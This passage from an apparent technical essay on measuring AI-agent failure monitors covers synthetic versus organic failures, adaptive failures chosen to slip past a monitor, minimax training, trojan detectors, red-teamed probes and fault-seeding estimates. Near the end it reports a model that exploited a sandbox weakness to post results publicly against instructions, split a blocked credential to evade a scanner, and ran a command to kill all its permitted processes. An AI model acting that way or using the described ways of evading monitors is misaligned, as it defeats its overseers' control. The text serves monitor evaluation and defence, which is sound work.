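Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures from the runs at the lower temperature, so those results are optimistic. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures using the total alone and 93% with required calls included. They raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be a few percent. On the same 120 tasks, a Llama agent failed 110 times, and the checks caught every failure without adjustment.

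A third check tests whether a tool's result has a form the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of injected content corruption, nearly always within one step. It also caught 44% of loops, but none of the other injected failures.

These checks depend on what their author anticipated, much as a generator does. If a faulty file reader reports an invoice for $1,240 as $12,400, all three checks pass. The agent made the required call, the result has a valid form, and the reported total matches the amounts it received. Dubey acknowledges that telemetry can't reveal a wrong but well-formed number, so finding one requires an outside source, such as the supplier's record. The checks would also miss a correct report sent to the wrong person, unless someone had thought to check the recipient.

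A language model used as a judge can look for failures that have no specific check. The one Dubey measured caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted content. The behavioral monitor caught all the corrupted content in that dataset, so the two could complement each other.

An earlier simulation assumed a much better judge, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms. In that simulation, calling the judge only when the monitor flagged a step achieved 82% of the detection possible from judging every step. With the judge's measured rates, the figure fell to 43%. Both results came from artificial telemetry, so neither predicts performance on real agents.

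Dubey also used the deterministic checks to repair runs. After a check failed, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue. Retrying without feedback fixed 16% of 55 failed runs, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Adding the specific values behind the failure to the message didn't help further, even though 26 of those messages contained the correct total. Naming the failed check raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. The repairs broke no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any.

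### Results from other one-class monitors

Activations may reveal failures that telemetry misses. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, fitted a monitor to the activations of successful runs on τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. A program determines success from the final state of the database. For each step, the monitor calculates

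z = √( (1/d) · Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ),

where h is a list of d activations, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of activation i in successful runs. The run's score is its highest z at any step.

The main test contained 660 runs, of which only 64 were successful. Most failures were organic cases of giving up, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for a baseline that only counted the steps in each run. The monitor's AUROC fell to 0.624 on failures with no tool errors, some of which came from another set of runs.

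Naagarajan and Streif estimate that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, only 25% of the monitor's alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. These figures imply that the monitor catches about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to rank runs for human review. As in Dubey's study, the baseline didn't carry over to a different agent, so each deployment needs its own calibration.

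In one respect, their results support leaving failures out of training. A supervised probe on the same activations did worse than the one-class distance, and using labeled failures to tune the weights of several signals raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862. The probe may have done worse because there were too few successful runs, since a classifier needs enough examples of both successes and failures.

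*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from labeled failures. Its agents solved escape-room puzzles built from small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every action without anyone injecting an error. About 20% of the 17,180 actions used to compare detectors were wrong. The best one-class method had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the best methods with labels for 5% of the errors and 0.88 for the best fully supervised method.

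But the supervised methods learned from organic errors by the same agents on the same kinds of task. A developer who has only injected failures lacks that advantage, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on injected failures would beat a one-class method. Ma and colleagues also found that one-class methods were often worse at detecting errors that made the agents fail a puzzle than errors in puzzles the agents still solved.

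A closer comparison comes from failure attribution. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes OAT, a method that learns how activations change from step to step in successful runs and then looks for the steps of a failed run that depart from this pattern. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, compared OAT with StepFinder, a classifier trained on synthetically corrupted runs, and with their own method, SOAP, which learns from failed runs without being told which step was wrong. The table gives the share of failures in which each method found the decisive step, using activations from the same 9-billion-parameter model:

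| Test failures | OAT (successful runs) | StepFinder (corrupted runs) | SOAP (failed runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-built systems | 16.7% | 15.9% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 10.1% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Captain-Agent | 15.4% | 18.3% | 35.7% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Magentic-One | 18.8% | 6.7% | 23.2% |
| CORRECT-Error | 56.5% | 30.0% | 61.8% |

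Neither successful runs nor corrupted ones were consistently better training data. On Who&When, both methods did about as well as a fixed guess that ignores the contents of the run. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the first step is right for 16% of failures in the algorithm-built systems, and always naming the last is right for 12% in the hand-built one. SOAP did much better, which suggests that organic failures are useful even when nobody has located the error. However, SOAP's developers ran the comparison and used labels for a fifth of each dataset to choose its settings.

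### Adding a few real failures

A developer who starts with only healthy and injected examples will usually collect some organic failures over time. Factories have a similar shortage of defective products to train on. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) tested how many faulty examples a supervised detector needs to be worth using. With fewer than about 20, one-class methods did best. With 30 to 50, supervised methods and hybrids of supervised and one-class methods improved greatly.

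Their data were simulated, and the training faults came from the same distribution as the test faults. The threshold of 20 therefore applies to organic failures, and a developer can't reach it by injecting artificial ones, however many. Wheat and colleagues warn that artificial defects don't fully replace real ones if the two differ, and that making artificial defects requires knowing which defects to look for.

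A few real examples can still complement a large synthetic set. Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, trained an image classifier to inspect screen-printed foils from a factory. For one camera setup, the training data had about 100,000 images of good prints and nearly as many with synthetic defects. They then mixed in real defects and tested the classifier on 74 others:

| Real defects added to training | Defects caught | False alarms |
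|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 0.6% |
| 9 small defects, such as dots and scratches | 66.2% | 0.3% |
| 9 defects that spread over an area | 91.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 of both types | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| All 146 available | 97.3% | 0.2% |

The generator could imitate small marks but not area defects, such as the broad streaks left by a squeegee, the blade that presses ink through the screen. After training only on synthetic defects, the classifier missed 28 real ones, 23 of which were area defects. Adding nine real area defects to the training data closed most of this gap, while adding nine real small defects, which resembled the synthetic ones, helped little. With another camera setup, where the area defects looked more like the synthetic marks, adding ten real defects of both types improved detection only from 76.8% to 84.2%.

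Methods trained only on good prints caught at most 55% of defects with the first camera setup, and raised more false alarms. With the second setup, the best of these methods caught 92.6%, well above purely synthetic training, but its false-alarm rate was 1.0%, compared with 0.7% for synthetic training. These methods had far fewer training images, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general.

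The improvement from nine defects may also be somewhat overstated. Krassnig and Gruber selected the nine at random only once, and a different nine might have helped less. They had too few defects for a separate validation set, so they used the test images to choose the final model and its threshold.

To keep the nine images of real defects from being too rare among 200,000 others, Krassnig and Gruber gave each training image a 1 in 32 chance of being replaced by one of them. Each of the nine therefore appeared about 700 times per pass through the data, varied by changes such as rotation and scaling. A failed agent run is harder to vary, because changing an amount or removing a step can change whether the run failed. For the invoice agent, the developer could instead rerun the task from just before the failure began, using different suppliers and file formats, and keep the runs that failed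 in the same way. If there is time to collect only a few failures, the printing results suggest starting with those that the generator can't produce.

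## Failures chosen with the monitor in view

A failure is adaptive when its source chooses its form based on what the monitor detects. A faulty file reader drops the same rows whether or not a monitor is running, so its failures aren't adaptive. But a dishonest supplier who wants the invoice agent to overpay may notice what gets caught. If inflated amounts set off alarms and duplicate invoices don't, the supplier can send duplicates. The monitor's average detection rate is then a poor guide to how often it will catch the supplier.

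### The average and the worst mode

Suppose failures come in 20 equally common modes. The monitor catches 95% of the failures in 19 of them and 10% in the last. If pᵢ is the share of failures in mode i and dᵢ is the detection rate for that mode, then

overall detection rate = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ = (19 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 20 ≈ 91%.

An adaptive source controls the shares pᵢ. If it can identify the weak mode and produces only failures of that kind, the detection rate drops to the smallest dᵢ, which is 10%. If it has only partial information about which mode is weak and puts half of its failures there, the rate is about 53%.

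This changes which improvements are worth making. Raising the 19 strong modes from 95% to 99% lifts the average to almost 95% but leaves the weak mode at 10%. Raising the weak mode from 10% to 50% adds only two points to the average, but it makes the monitor five times as likely to catch a source that has found the weakness.

Repeated attempts can help the monitor if an alarm ends them, for example because the company stops paying the supplier. If the monitor catches each failure independently with probability d, it misses k failures in a row with probability (1 − d)^k and misses an average of (1 − d)/d before the first alarm. A source that picks modes at random gets an average of about 0.1 failures past this monitor before the first alarm, while one that always uses the weak mode gets 9. Even in the weak mode, the chance of avoiding an alarm for 22 attempts is below 10%.

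If alarms don't end the attempts, repetition helps the source instead. When a monitor catches 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 64%. Attempts may also not be independent. A detection rate of 10% could mean that the monitor always catches one of ten forms of duplicate invoice and never catches the other nine. A supplier who kept using a form that had worked would then never set off an alarm.

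### Attackers, optimization and unintended selection

A human attacker chooses failures deliberately but may know little about the monitor and have only a few chances to learn more. The monitor's detection rate against such an attacker probably lies between its average across failure modes and its rate on the worst mode. Keeping the monitor's details secret helps keep the rate near the average.

Secrecy about the monitor is less useful when someone optimizes a system against the monitor's verdicts. Suppose the developer trains the invoice agent with a penalty for every flagged run. The penalty falls whether the agent fails less often or fails in ways the monitor misses. Training needs no description of the monitor, because it adjusts the agent in response to thousands of verdicts.

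Failures can also become adaptive without an attacker or a penalty. Suppose the developer simply collects the failures that the monitor catches and retrains the agent to avoid them. If each round of retraining removes exactly the share of each mode that the monitor catches, the 20 modes change as follows:

| Rounds of retraining | Failures remaining | Share in the weak mode | Share the monitor catches |
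|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 91% |
| 1 | 9% | 49% | 54% |
| 2 | 4% | 94% | 15% |

The agent now has 96% fewer failures, but the monitor misses most of those that remain, even though nobody has altered it or tried to fool it. The monitor would still score 91% on the original test set. In real retraining, fixing one failure mode might also reduce others, including the one the monitor mostly misses.

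A developer can limit this kind of selection by keeping a second monitor whose verdicts never influence the agent's training. The second monitor's detection rate could still fall if it is weak on the same failure mode as the monitor used in training.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes a monitor's average loss over the failures that the generator happens to produce. Minimax training prepares for the worst of them instead:

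min over θ of [ max over g in G of L(θ, g) ].

Here θ stands for the monitor's parameters, g for a way of producing failures, G for the set of permitted ways, and L for the monitor's loss. The generator searches G for the g whose failures the monitor handles worst. The monitor then trains on those failures, and the two steps alternate.

For example, suppose the invoice agent's monitor adds up three weighted signals (duration, uncertainty and report length), which follow N(0,1) independently in healthy runs. The generator may raise either duration or uncertainty by 3 standard deviations, but it may not touch the report's length. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the detection rates are:

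| Weights | Duration raised | Uncertainty raised | Report length raised (outside G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| Duration and uncertainty equally (minimax) | 68% | 68% | 5% |

The minimax monitor catches 68% of the permitted failures, however the source chooses among them. But if nobody was choosing the failures and 95% of them raised the duration, the monitor that reads only duration would catch more, 87% overall.

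The guarantee also applies only within G. The minimax monitor gives report length no weight, so it catches failures that change only report length at the same rate as it flags healthy runs. Adding report length to G would fix this but lower the guaranteed detection rate for the other two signals.

Making G as large as possible doesn't work either. If G includes failures so mild that they barely change any signal, the generator will pick those, and no monitor can tell them from healthy runs. The developer therefore has to set a minimum severity as well as list the kinds of failure allowed. The guarantee also requires the search to find the worst permitted failure, and a language model that writes difficult examples may miss it without anyone knowing.

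### Unforeseen distortions of images

Researchers studied this limit in image classifiers years before agent monitors existed. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers against eight types of distortion, each optimized to cause mistakes. They wanted to know how well training against one type would protect against others.

They scored each classifier against a distortion A by comparing it with specialists:

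score = 100 × Σ accuracy against A / Σ best accuracy after training against A.

The sums run over six strengths of the distortion. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as networks trained against A itself. The best-known training method limits how much any single pixel may change, and the table shows the results as Kang and colleagues raised that limit. The last column averages results across six types of distortion that the classifiers were not trained on, including warping, fog and snow.

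| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on undistorted images | Score on the same type | Average score on unforeseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 86.7% | 7 | 14 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46 | 31 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72 | 42 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89 | 38 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88 | 32 |

At first, training against one type helped with all types. Raising the limit above 4 kept improving the score on the same type for a while, but made the classifiers worse on unforeseen types. A developer who tested only on the type used in training would have chosen a limit of 16 and missed the decline.

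Limiting the total change to an image, rather than the change to each pixel, raised the average on unforeseen types to 50.7. Kang and colleagues then trained against both kinds of limit, using whichever distorted version of each image produced the greater loss. This is minimax training with a larger permitted set, and it took twice as much computation but raised the average to only 50.9. Specialists scored above 80 on every type, so the classifiers could have done much better with the right distortion in their training.

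Weaker distortions sometimes did more harm than stronger ones. Random snowfall barely affected the classifiers, but optimized snow with lighter flakes caused confident mistakes. Similarly, a generator that samples failures at random may never produce the ones a monitor handles worst, even if it produces severe ones.

Training on varied alterations also helped somewhat, even without a search for the worst case. A method that mixes simple random alterations of the training images raised the average on unforeseen distortion types from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on undistorted images. This is far below the 50.7 reached by training against optimized distortions, but that training lowered accuracy on undistorted images by about ten points.

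These classifiers had to name what a picture shows, which is a different task from spotting a failure. Kang and colleagues also don't claim that their six types of distortion represent all possible ones. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) later reported a modest average gain of 3.7% over the next-best method on attacks left out of training. Those attacks all make small changes to pixels, so they are probably closer to the training distortions than fog or snow would be.

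### Detectors of trojaned networks

A monitor trained on a broad enough family of failures can generalize much better. A trojaned network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and then gives the attacker's chosen answer. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a meta-classifier that uses a network's answers to ten carefully chosen inputs to decide whether the network contains a trojan.

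They trained it on 2,048 healthy networks and 2,048 trojaned ones, each with a random trigger. The formula for adding a trigger to an input x was

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x),

where m marks the area that the trigger covers, t is its pattern and α is its transparency. Xu and colleagues drew all three at random, along with the answer that the trigger should produce. Across nine combinations of task and attack, the detector's average AUROC was 0.97. They then tested it on trojans that differed from the training family in one respect:

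| What was new | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The trigger's shape | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| The goal (shifting every label instead of producing one chosen label) | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| The way of planting the trojan | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| The network's design | 0.81 to 0.90 |

These results look far better than those for image distortions, but the new triggers were similar to the old ones. Hearts, apples and diagonal lines all fit the formula with a different m. The new goals and planting methods are stronger evidence because they fall outside the random family.

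A one-class version was much less consistent. It almost perfectly detected one attack on electricity-use data, but did no better than chance on two of the nine combinations. Including the manufactured trojans clearly helped here. But none of these tests involved a source that knew the detector. Xu and colleagues found that a source with full knowledge could always evade it, while a partly randomized version of the detector still reached an AUROC of about 0.9 against such a source.

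Later evidence on trojan detectors is more mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multiyear program at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors in rounds, each with its own collection of networks. Evaluators then tested the detectors from three image rounds on networks from the other two, and many that had done well in their own round did poorly. One team's detectors generalized better in later rounds. Another team's final detectors did well in their own round but not on networks from the two earlier ones.

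Techniques were even harder to move between fields, and one that worked on images often failed on language until the teams substantially reworked it. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea.

Their experiments with activation probes show how a median can hide a group of trojans that probes detect less well. For each trojan in a set of language models, evaluators trained probes to recognize when the trojan was active, and took the best layer's AUROC. The median was 0.993. The average was 0.998 for trojans whose training examples placed the attacker's response right after the trigger, but 0.865 for those that placed it anywhere later in the text, even though each probe had trained on the trigger it was tested on. *Proactive Adversarial Defense* (2024)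 describes a similar pattern for images, with accuracy above 95% on several unseen triggers and lower accuracy on triggers that change only a few pixels.

### Red-teamed examples for probes

A developer can also search for inputs that a monitor misclassifies and train on them. Checkervarty tried this with the probes for high-stakes conversations, harmful replies and ignored instructions. One language model wrote conversations that it predicted the probe would misclassify, and another labeled them. When the probe's output differed from the label, Checkervarty added the conversation to the training data, along with a minimally edited version that belonged to the opposite class, and trained a new probe. Checkervarty repeated this process for ten rounds.

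The table gives the average AUROC when the language models also received a description of the kinds of conversation in the test sets:

| Concept | Before red-teaming | After ten rounds | Best ordinary synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| High-stakes | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| Harmful | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.907 |

Red-teaming improved the instruction probes by 0.12 and the high-stakes probes by 0.05, but the harmful probes by less than 0.01. Red-teamed examples never beat the best set of ordinary generated examples for the same concept. The ordinary sets were larger, with 590 examples, but size explains little of the difference for the instruction probes. For those probes, about 250 red-teamed examples did roughly as well as 170 to 350 examples generated from a detailed prompt.

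More red-teaming could make probes worse. When Checkervarty pooled the successful examples from three language models that had no description of the test sets, high-stakes probes trained on them scored 0.12 lower than probes trained without them. Conversations that fool a probe are unusual, and a probe trained on too many of them may become worse at ordinary cases.

However, all these scores are averages over fixed test conversations. They show that red-teaming is a poor substitute for describing the expected failures well, but they don't measure whether the probes became harder to fool. A fair test would run a new attacker against each finished probe and compare the worst results. The method also can't train a probe to detect failures that the labeling model misses.

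### Layered monitors and fresh tests

The usual response to adaptive failures is to use several safeguards instead of a single monitor. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data and models come from, filters during use and continuous monitoring for odd behavior. A failure then gets through only if every layer misses it, which helps most if the layers miss different kinds of failure.

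Suppose a developer adds a second monitor to the one with the weak mode and acts on an alarm from either. If their misses are independent within each mode, the combined detection rates are:

| Second monitor | Average over 20 modes | Worst mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 10% |
| Catches 60% of every mode | 96% | 64% |
| Same detection rates as the original | 96% | 19% |

The monitor that catches 60% of everything is by far the better addition, even though it looks mediocre on its own. The two options would look equal if compared by their averages. With either addition, the two monitors would have to share one false-alarm budget, so some of these detections would be lost.

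How the layers are connected matters just as much. To save computation, Reese and colleagues suggest combining lightweight, less accurate defenses with accurate ones that need more computation. But if the accurate monitor reads only the runs that the lightweight one flags, it never sees the failures that the lightweight one misses. With the numbers above, this arrangement would catch 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, of failures in the weak mode. Also sending the accurate monitor a random sample of unflagged runs would give it some chance of finding the failures that the lightweight one missed.

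Monitoring layers can still develop a common weakness as the agent changes. After each change to the agent or a monitor, developers need to search again for failures that all the layers miss, and judge the system by the worst failure mode they find. A record of past misses is not enough, because an adaptive source can switch to a different failure.

Developers who test a monitor repeatedly may gradually fit it to the test. Reese and colleagues checked for this with two hidden collections of networks. Teams received scores on one collection throughout a round, while evaluators used the other as a further check. Several teams' detectors did better on their training networks than on either hidden collection. However, they did no better on the collection used for repeated scoring than on the other, so the teams had apparently not fitted their detectors to it. The developer of the invoice agent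 could copy this arrangement by using some newly found failures to improve the monitors and withholding others until the next version is ready.

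## Estimating what a monitor will miss

A monitor's alarms show which failures it caught but not how many it missed. Software testers face the same problem, because tests don't show how many bugs remain in a program. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known bugs in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate the number of unknown ones. The method became known as fault seeding.

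A developer can do the same with a monitor by mixing injected failures into the runs it checks. Suppose the developer plants 100 failures among a month of invoice runs. The monitor flags 80 of them, along with 24 runs that reviewers confirm as organic failures. If it catches organic failures at the same rate as planted ones, then

organic failures in total = 24 / (80/100) = 30,

and it missed 6. Chance makes this estimate somewhat imprecise. Catching 80 of 100 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 71% to 87%, which would put the number missed between about 4 and 10.

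The error can be much larger if organic failures are harder or easier to detect than planted ones. If the monitor catches only 40% of organic failures, half its rate on planted ones, then the 24 it flagged came from a total of 60 and it missed 36. If it catches 96%, there were 25 and it missed one. The developer sees the same two numbers, 80 and 24, in every case, so planting more failures can't show which estimate is right.

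### Artificial and real bugs in software

Software researchers have tested this assumption with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as a deleted statement. A set of tests detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs.

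When developers find a bug, they usually add a test that exposes it. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the new test should also detect at least one mutant that the old tests missed. It did so for 73% of the bugs. Better rules for making mutants could have covered 32 of the remaining 95, but the researchers saw no obvious rule for the other 63. In 37 of those, the algorithm was wrong and developers had to modify or rewrite it. An invoice agent that selects March's invoices by payment date instead of issue date has a similar fault, because it correctly carries out each step of a wrong plan.

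In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests. Sets that detected more mutants were usually more likely to detect the real bug too, and the correlation was mostly moderate or strong.

However, larger sets of tests detect more injected faults and more real ones. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, repeated the analysis on 231 of the same bugs and 68 from C programs. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the sets varied in size, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when they were the same size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, dispute that size is a confounding variable and propose a different way to account for size, so the strength of the relationship is still contested.

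A monitor's false-alarm rate can have the same effect as the size of a set of tests. Monitors that flag more runs tend to catch more failures of every kind, so they score higher on both injected and organic failures even if the two kinds have little in common. To test whether one score predicts the other, a developer should compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate.

Mutants may be more useful for choosing between sets of tests than for estimating what the tests will miss. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test sets that detected the most mutants with random sets of the same size. The top sets improved detection of real bugs by an average of 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. These averages exclude bugs that showed no statistically significant improvement, including 40% of the Java bugs. Similarly, synthetic runs were good enough for choosing a scheming monitor's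 prompt but not for refining it.

Papadakis and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real bug. But for half of the bugs, the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A large generator may therefore produce some good substitutes for an organic failure, but they will hardly affect an average over all its output.

Starting from reports of real failures is one way to get more good substitutes for them. *iBiR* (2020) describes a method that uses a bug report to choose where in a program to inject faults. With 100 injected faults, it produced faults linked to the real bug in 36% of cases, compared with less than 1% for ordinary mutants. A developer could similarly base injected failures on incident reports, but these cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

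### Injected faults that are too easy to find

Bugs in released software are the ones that testing missed. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, checked whether injected bugs are also hard for tests to find. A tool injected more than 76,000 bugs, of the types most common in released software, into two databases (MySQL and PostgreSQL) and an operating system for embedded devices (RTEMS). Natella then ran 50 of the developers' own tests on every faulty version, for a total of 3.8 million runs.

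*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) counts an injected bug as unrepresentative if more than half of the tests caught it, because developers would have found such a bug before release. By this measure, 15% of the injected bugs were unrepresentative in MySQL, 23% in PostgreSQL and 72% in RTEMS. A bug's location in the program made a significant difference but its type didn't, so injecting realistic types of bugs didn't guarantee realistic bugs. Natella and Cotroneo recommend filtering out unrepresentative bugs automatically.

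Natella also ran a long, demanding workload against more than 9,000 of the injected MySQL bugs that few or no tests had caught. Only 2.4% of them caused a failure, which confirms that they were hard to find. The experiments identify injected bugs that are too easy to find, but they don't show that the others are realistic, because they include no real bugs for comparison.

Easy planted failures can make a monitor look much better than it is. Suppose 60 of the 100 planted invoice failures were so blatant that a simple check would have stopped them before they reached the monitor. Suppose also that the monitor caught all 60 but only 20 of the other 40. If the organic failures that reach it are all as hard as those 40, it catches half of them. The 24 it flagged would then be half of 48, so it would have missed 24, four times the first estimate.

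Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real bugs but that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Just and colleagues note that only one of the eight programs in that experiment contained real bugs. Other researchers repeated the work on the program with real bugs, using a different tool, and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real bugs.

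*Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?* (2014) compares 43,742 real crash logs from Linux with the results of injecting 50,000 faults into its file system. The injected failures did not represent the real ones, judging by the causes of the crashes and the parts of the system that crashed. This result is preliminary, and either unrealistic faults or an unrealistic workload could explain it.

How realistic an artificial fault in a neural network is seems to depend on when it is introduced. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared faults introduced before training, such as wrong labels in the data, with changes to an already trained network. It measured how often the inputs that reveal an artificial fault also reveal the real one, and how similar the two faults are overall. Faults introduced before training were more realistic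 on both measures, but they take far more computation because each one requires training a new network. Their greater realism may be another reason to let an agent continue its run after a fault is injected.

None of these studies provides a correction factor for monitors. A developer has to test a monitor on some organic failures to learn how detectable they are compared with planted ones.

### When only a few organic failures are available

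The failures used to measure a monitor's miss rate have to come to light without its help, for example through complaints from suppliers or an audit of the accounts. Failures that the monitor found can't be used, because it caught every one of them.

Gao's calculation for false alarms on healthy runs also works for missed failures. If p is the share that the monitor misses, setting (1 − p)^n to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit after n independent failures with no misses:

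p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives exact limits, including those for a monitor that misses one failure:

| Organic failures tested | Upper limit if none missed | Upper limit if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 36% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Dubey's runs without injected failures contained 11 organic failures. A monitor that caught all 11 could still miss almost a quarter of such failures. With 300 failures and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to 1%, but 300 near-copies of one incident would provide little more evidence than a single failure.

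The limit also applies only to the mix of failures in the sample. If the 300 failures are spread evenly over 20 modes, each mode has 15, and the monitor could still miss 18% of the failures in any one mode. This figure is more relevant when a dishonest supplier can choose the mode.

Injected failures make it easy to get a very low upper limit on a monitor's miss rate. A monitor that catches 10,000 out of 10,000 injected failures has an upper limit of 0.03%, but that limit applies only to failures from the same generator. Injecting more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how often the monitor will miss organic failures.

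A developer can also look for missed failures by reading a random sample of the runs that the monitor didn't flag. This requires no assumption about how detectable the failures are, but it takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 fails and the monitor catches none of the failures, a sample of 300 unflagged runs has a 74% chance of containing no failures.

### Failure modes that haven't occurred yet

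A sample of past failures can also help estimate how often new modes will appear. The method, known as Good–Turing estimation, comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It uses the number of modes that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next incident has a new mode ≈ modes seen exactly once / incidents so far.

If 8 of the invoice agent's 50 recorded incidents are the only ones of their failure mode, the chance that the next incident will have a new mode is about 8/50, or 16%. An incident picked at random from the 50 has a 16% chance of being one of those 8, and so of having a mode that none of the other 49 share. The next incident should have a new mode about as often.

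This estimate is rough because there are so few incidents. If another five modes occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in either direction. The estimate also doesn't show how many unseen modes there are, because one fairly common mode or a hundred rare ones could account for the same 16%.

The developer can combine this figure with separate miss rates for familiar and unfamiliar modes. If the monitor misses 10% of failures in known modes and 70% in new ones, then

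expected miss rate = 0.84 × 10% + 0.16 × 70% ≈ 20%.

The 70% could come from tests that leave whole failure modes out of training, like those on activation probes. Such tests are only a guide, because developers can leave out only the modes they already know about.

Good–Turing estimation assumes that incidents are independent and that the probability of each failure mode stays the same. A dishonest supplier violates these assumptions by looking for a mode that nobody has caught, so every incident could be a new mode. Changing the language model violates them too, because the new model may fail in ways the old one never did.

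The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides incidents into modes and on where the records come from. If every incident counted as its own mode, the estimate would be 100%. If the records include only incidents that the monitor flagged, they will omit any mode it always misses, and the estimate will be too low.

### Testing on past incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change, to an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could post results to a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to an internal chat. In another, after a scanner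 blocked an attempt that contained an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its code was running.

OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and built several new safeguards, including a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session. To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a few environments where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity, apparently meaning that they did little harm.

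The failures in this test were more realistic than most injected ones, because the misbehavior had arisen in actual use and OpenAI does not describe instructing the model to repeat it. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of environments, failures or misses, or the false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate a confidence limit. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test covers familiar failures rather than new ones.

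The judgment of low severity is also debatable in at least one case. The model ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. A monitor that missed this command could also miss a similar one that succeeds.

Rerunning an environment may not reproduce the original failure. OpenAI notes that the model may act differently each time, both by chance and because the reconstruction is imperfect. Ahmed and colleagues cite a similar problem in deep learning, where researchers could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections. A developer can avoid this by also running the new monitor on the saved record of the original incident, which always contains the failure. However, the record can't show how the agent would have reacted if the monitor had paused it.

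OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but the report doesn't give the number of runs or explain how OpenAI would have learned of a failure the monitor missed. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the replay test's results may not apply to the current version.

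In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's decision to take the model down but warned against repeatedly patching the latest problem. His concern also applies to the monitor. If developers add each observed failure to the monitor's tests, its score on past incidents can keep rising even if it gets no better at detecting new ones.

### What a test report should contain

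To support a claim about unseen failures, a test report has to show how the monitor performs as failures become less like its training data. The table gives invented results for the invoice agent's monitor:

| Test failures | Number | Missed | Upper 95% limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loops, same generator as in training | 300 | 0 | 1% |
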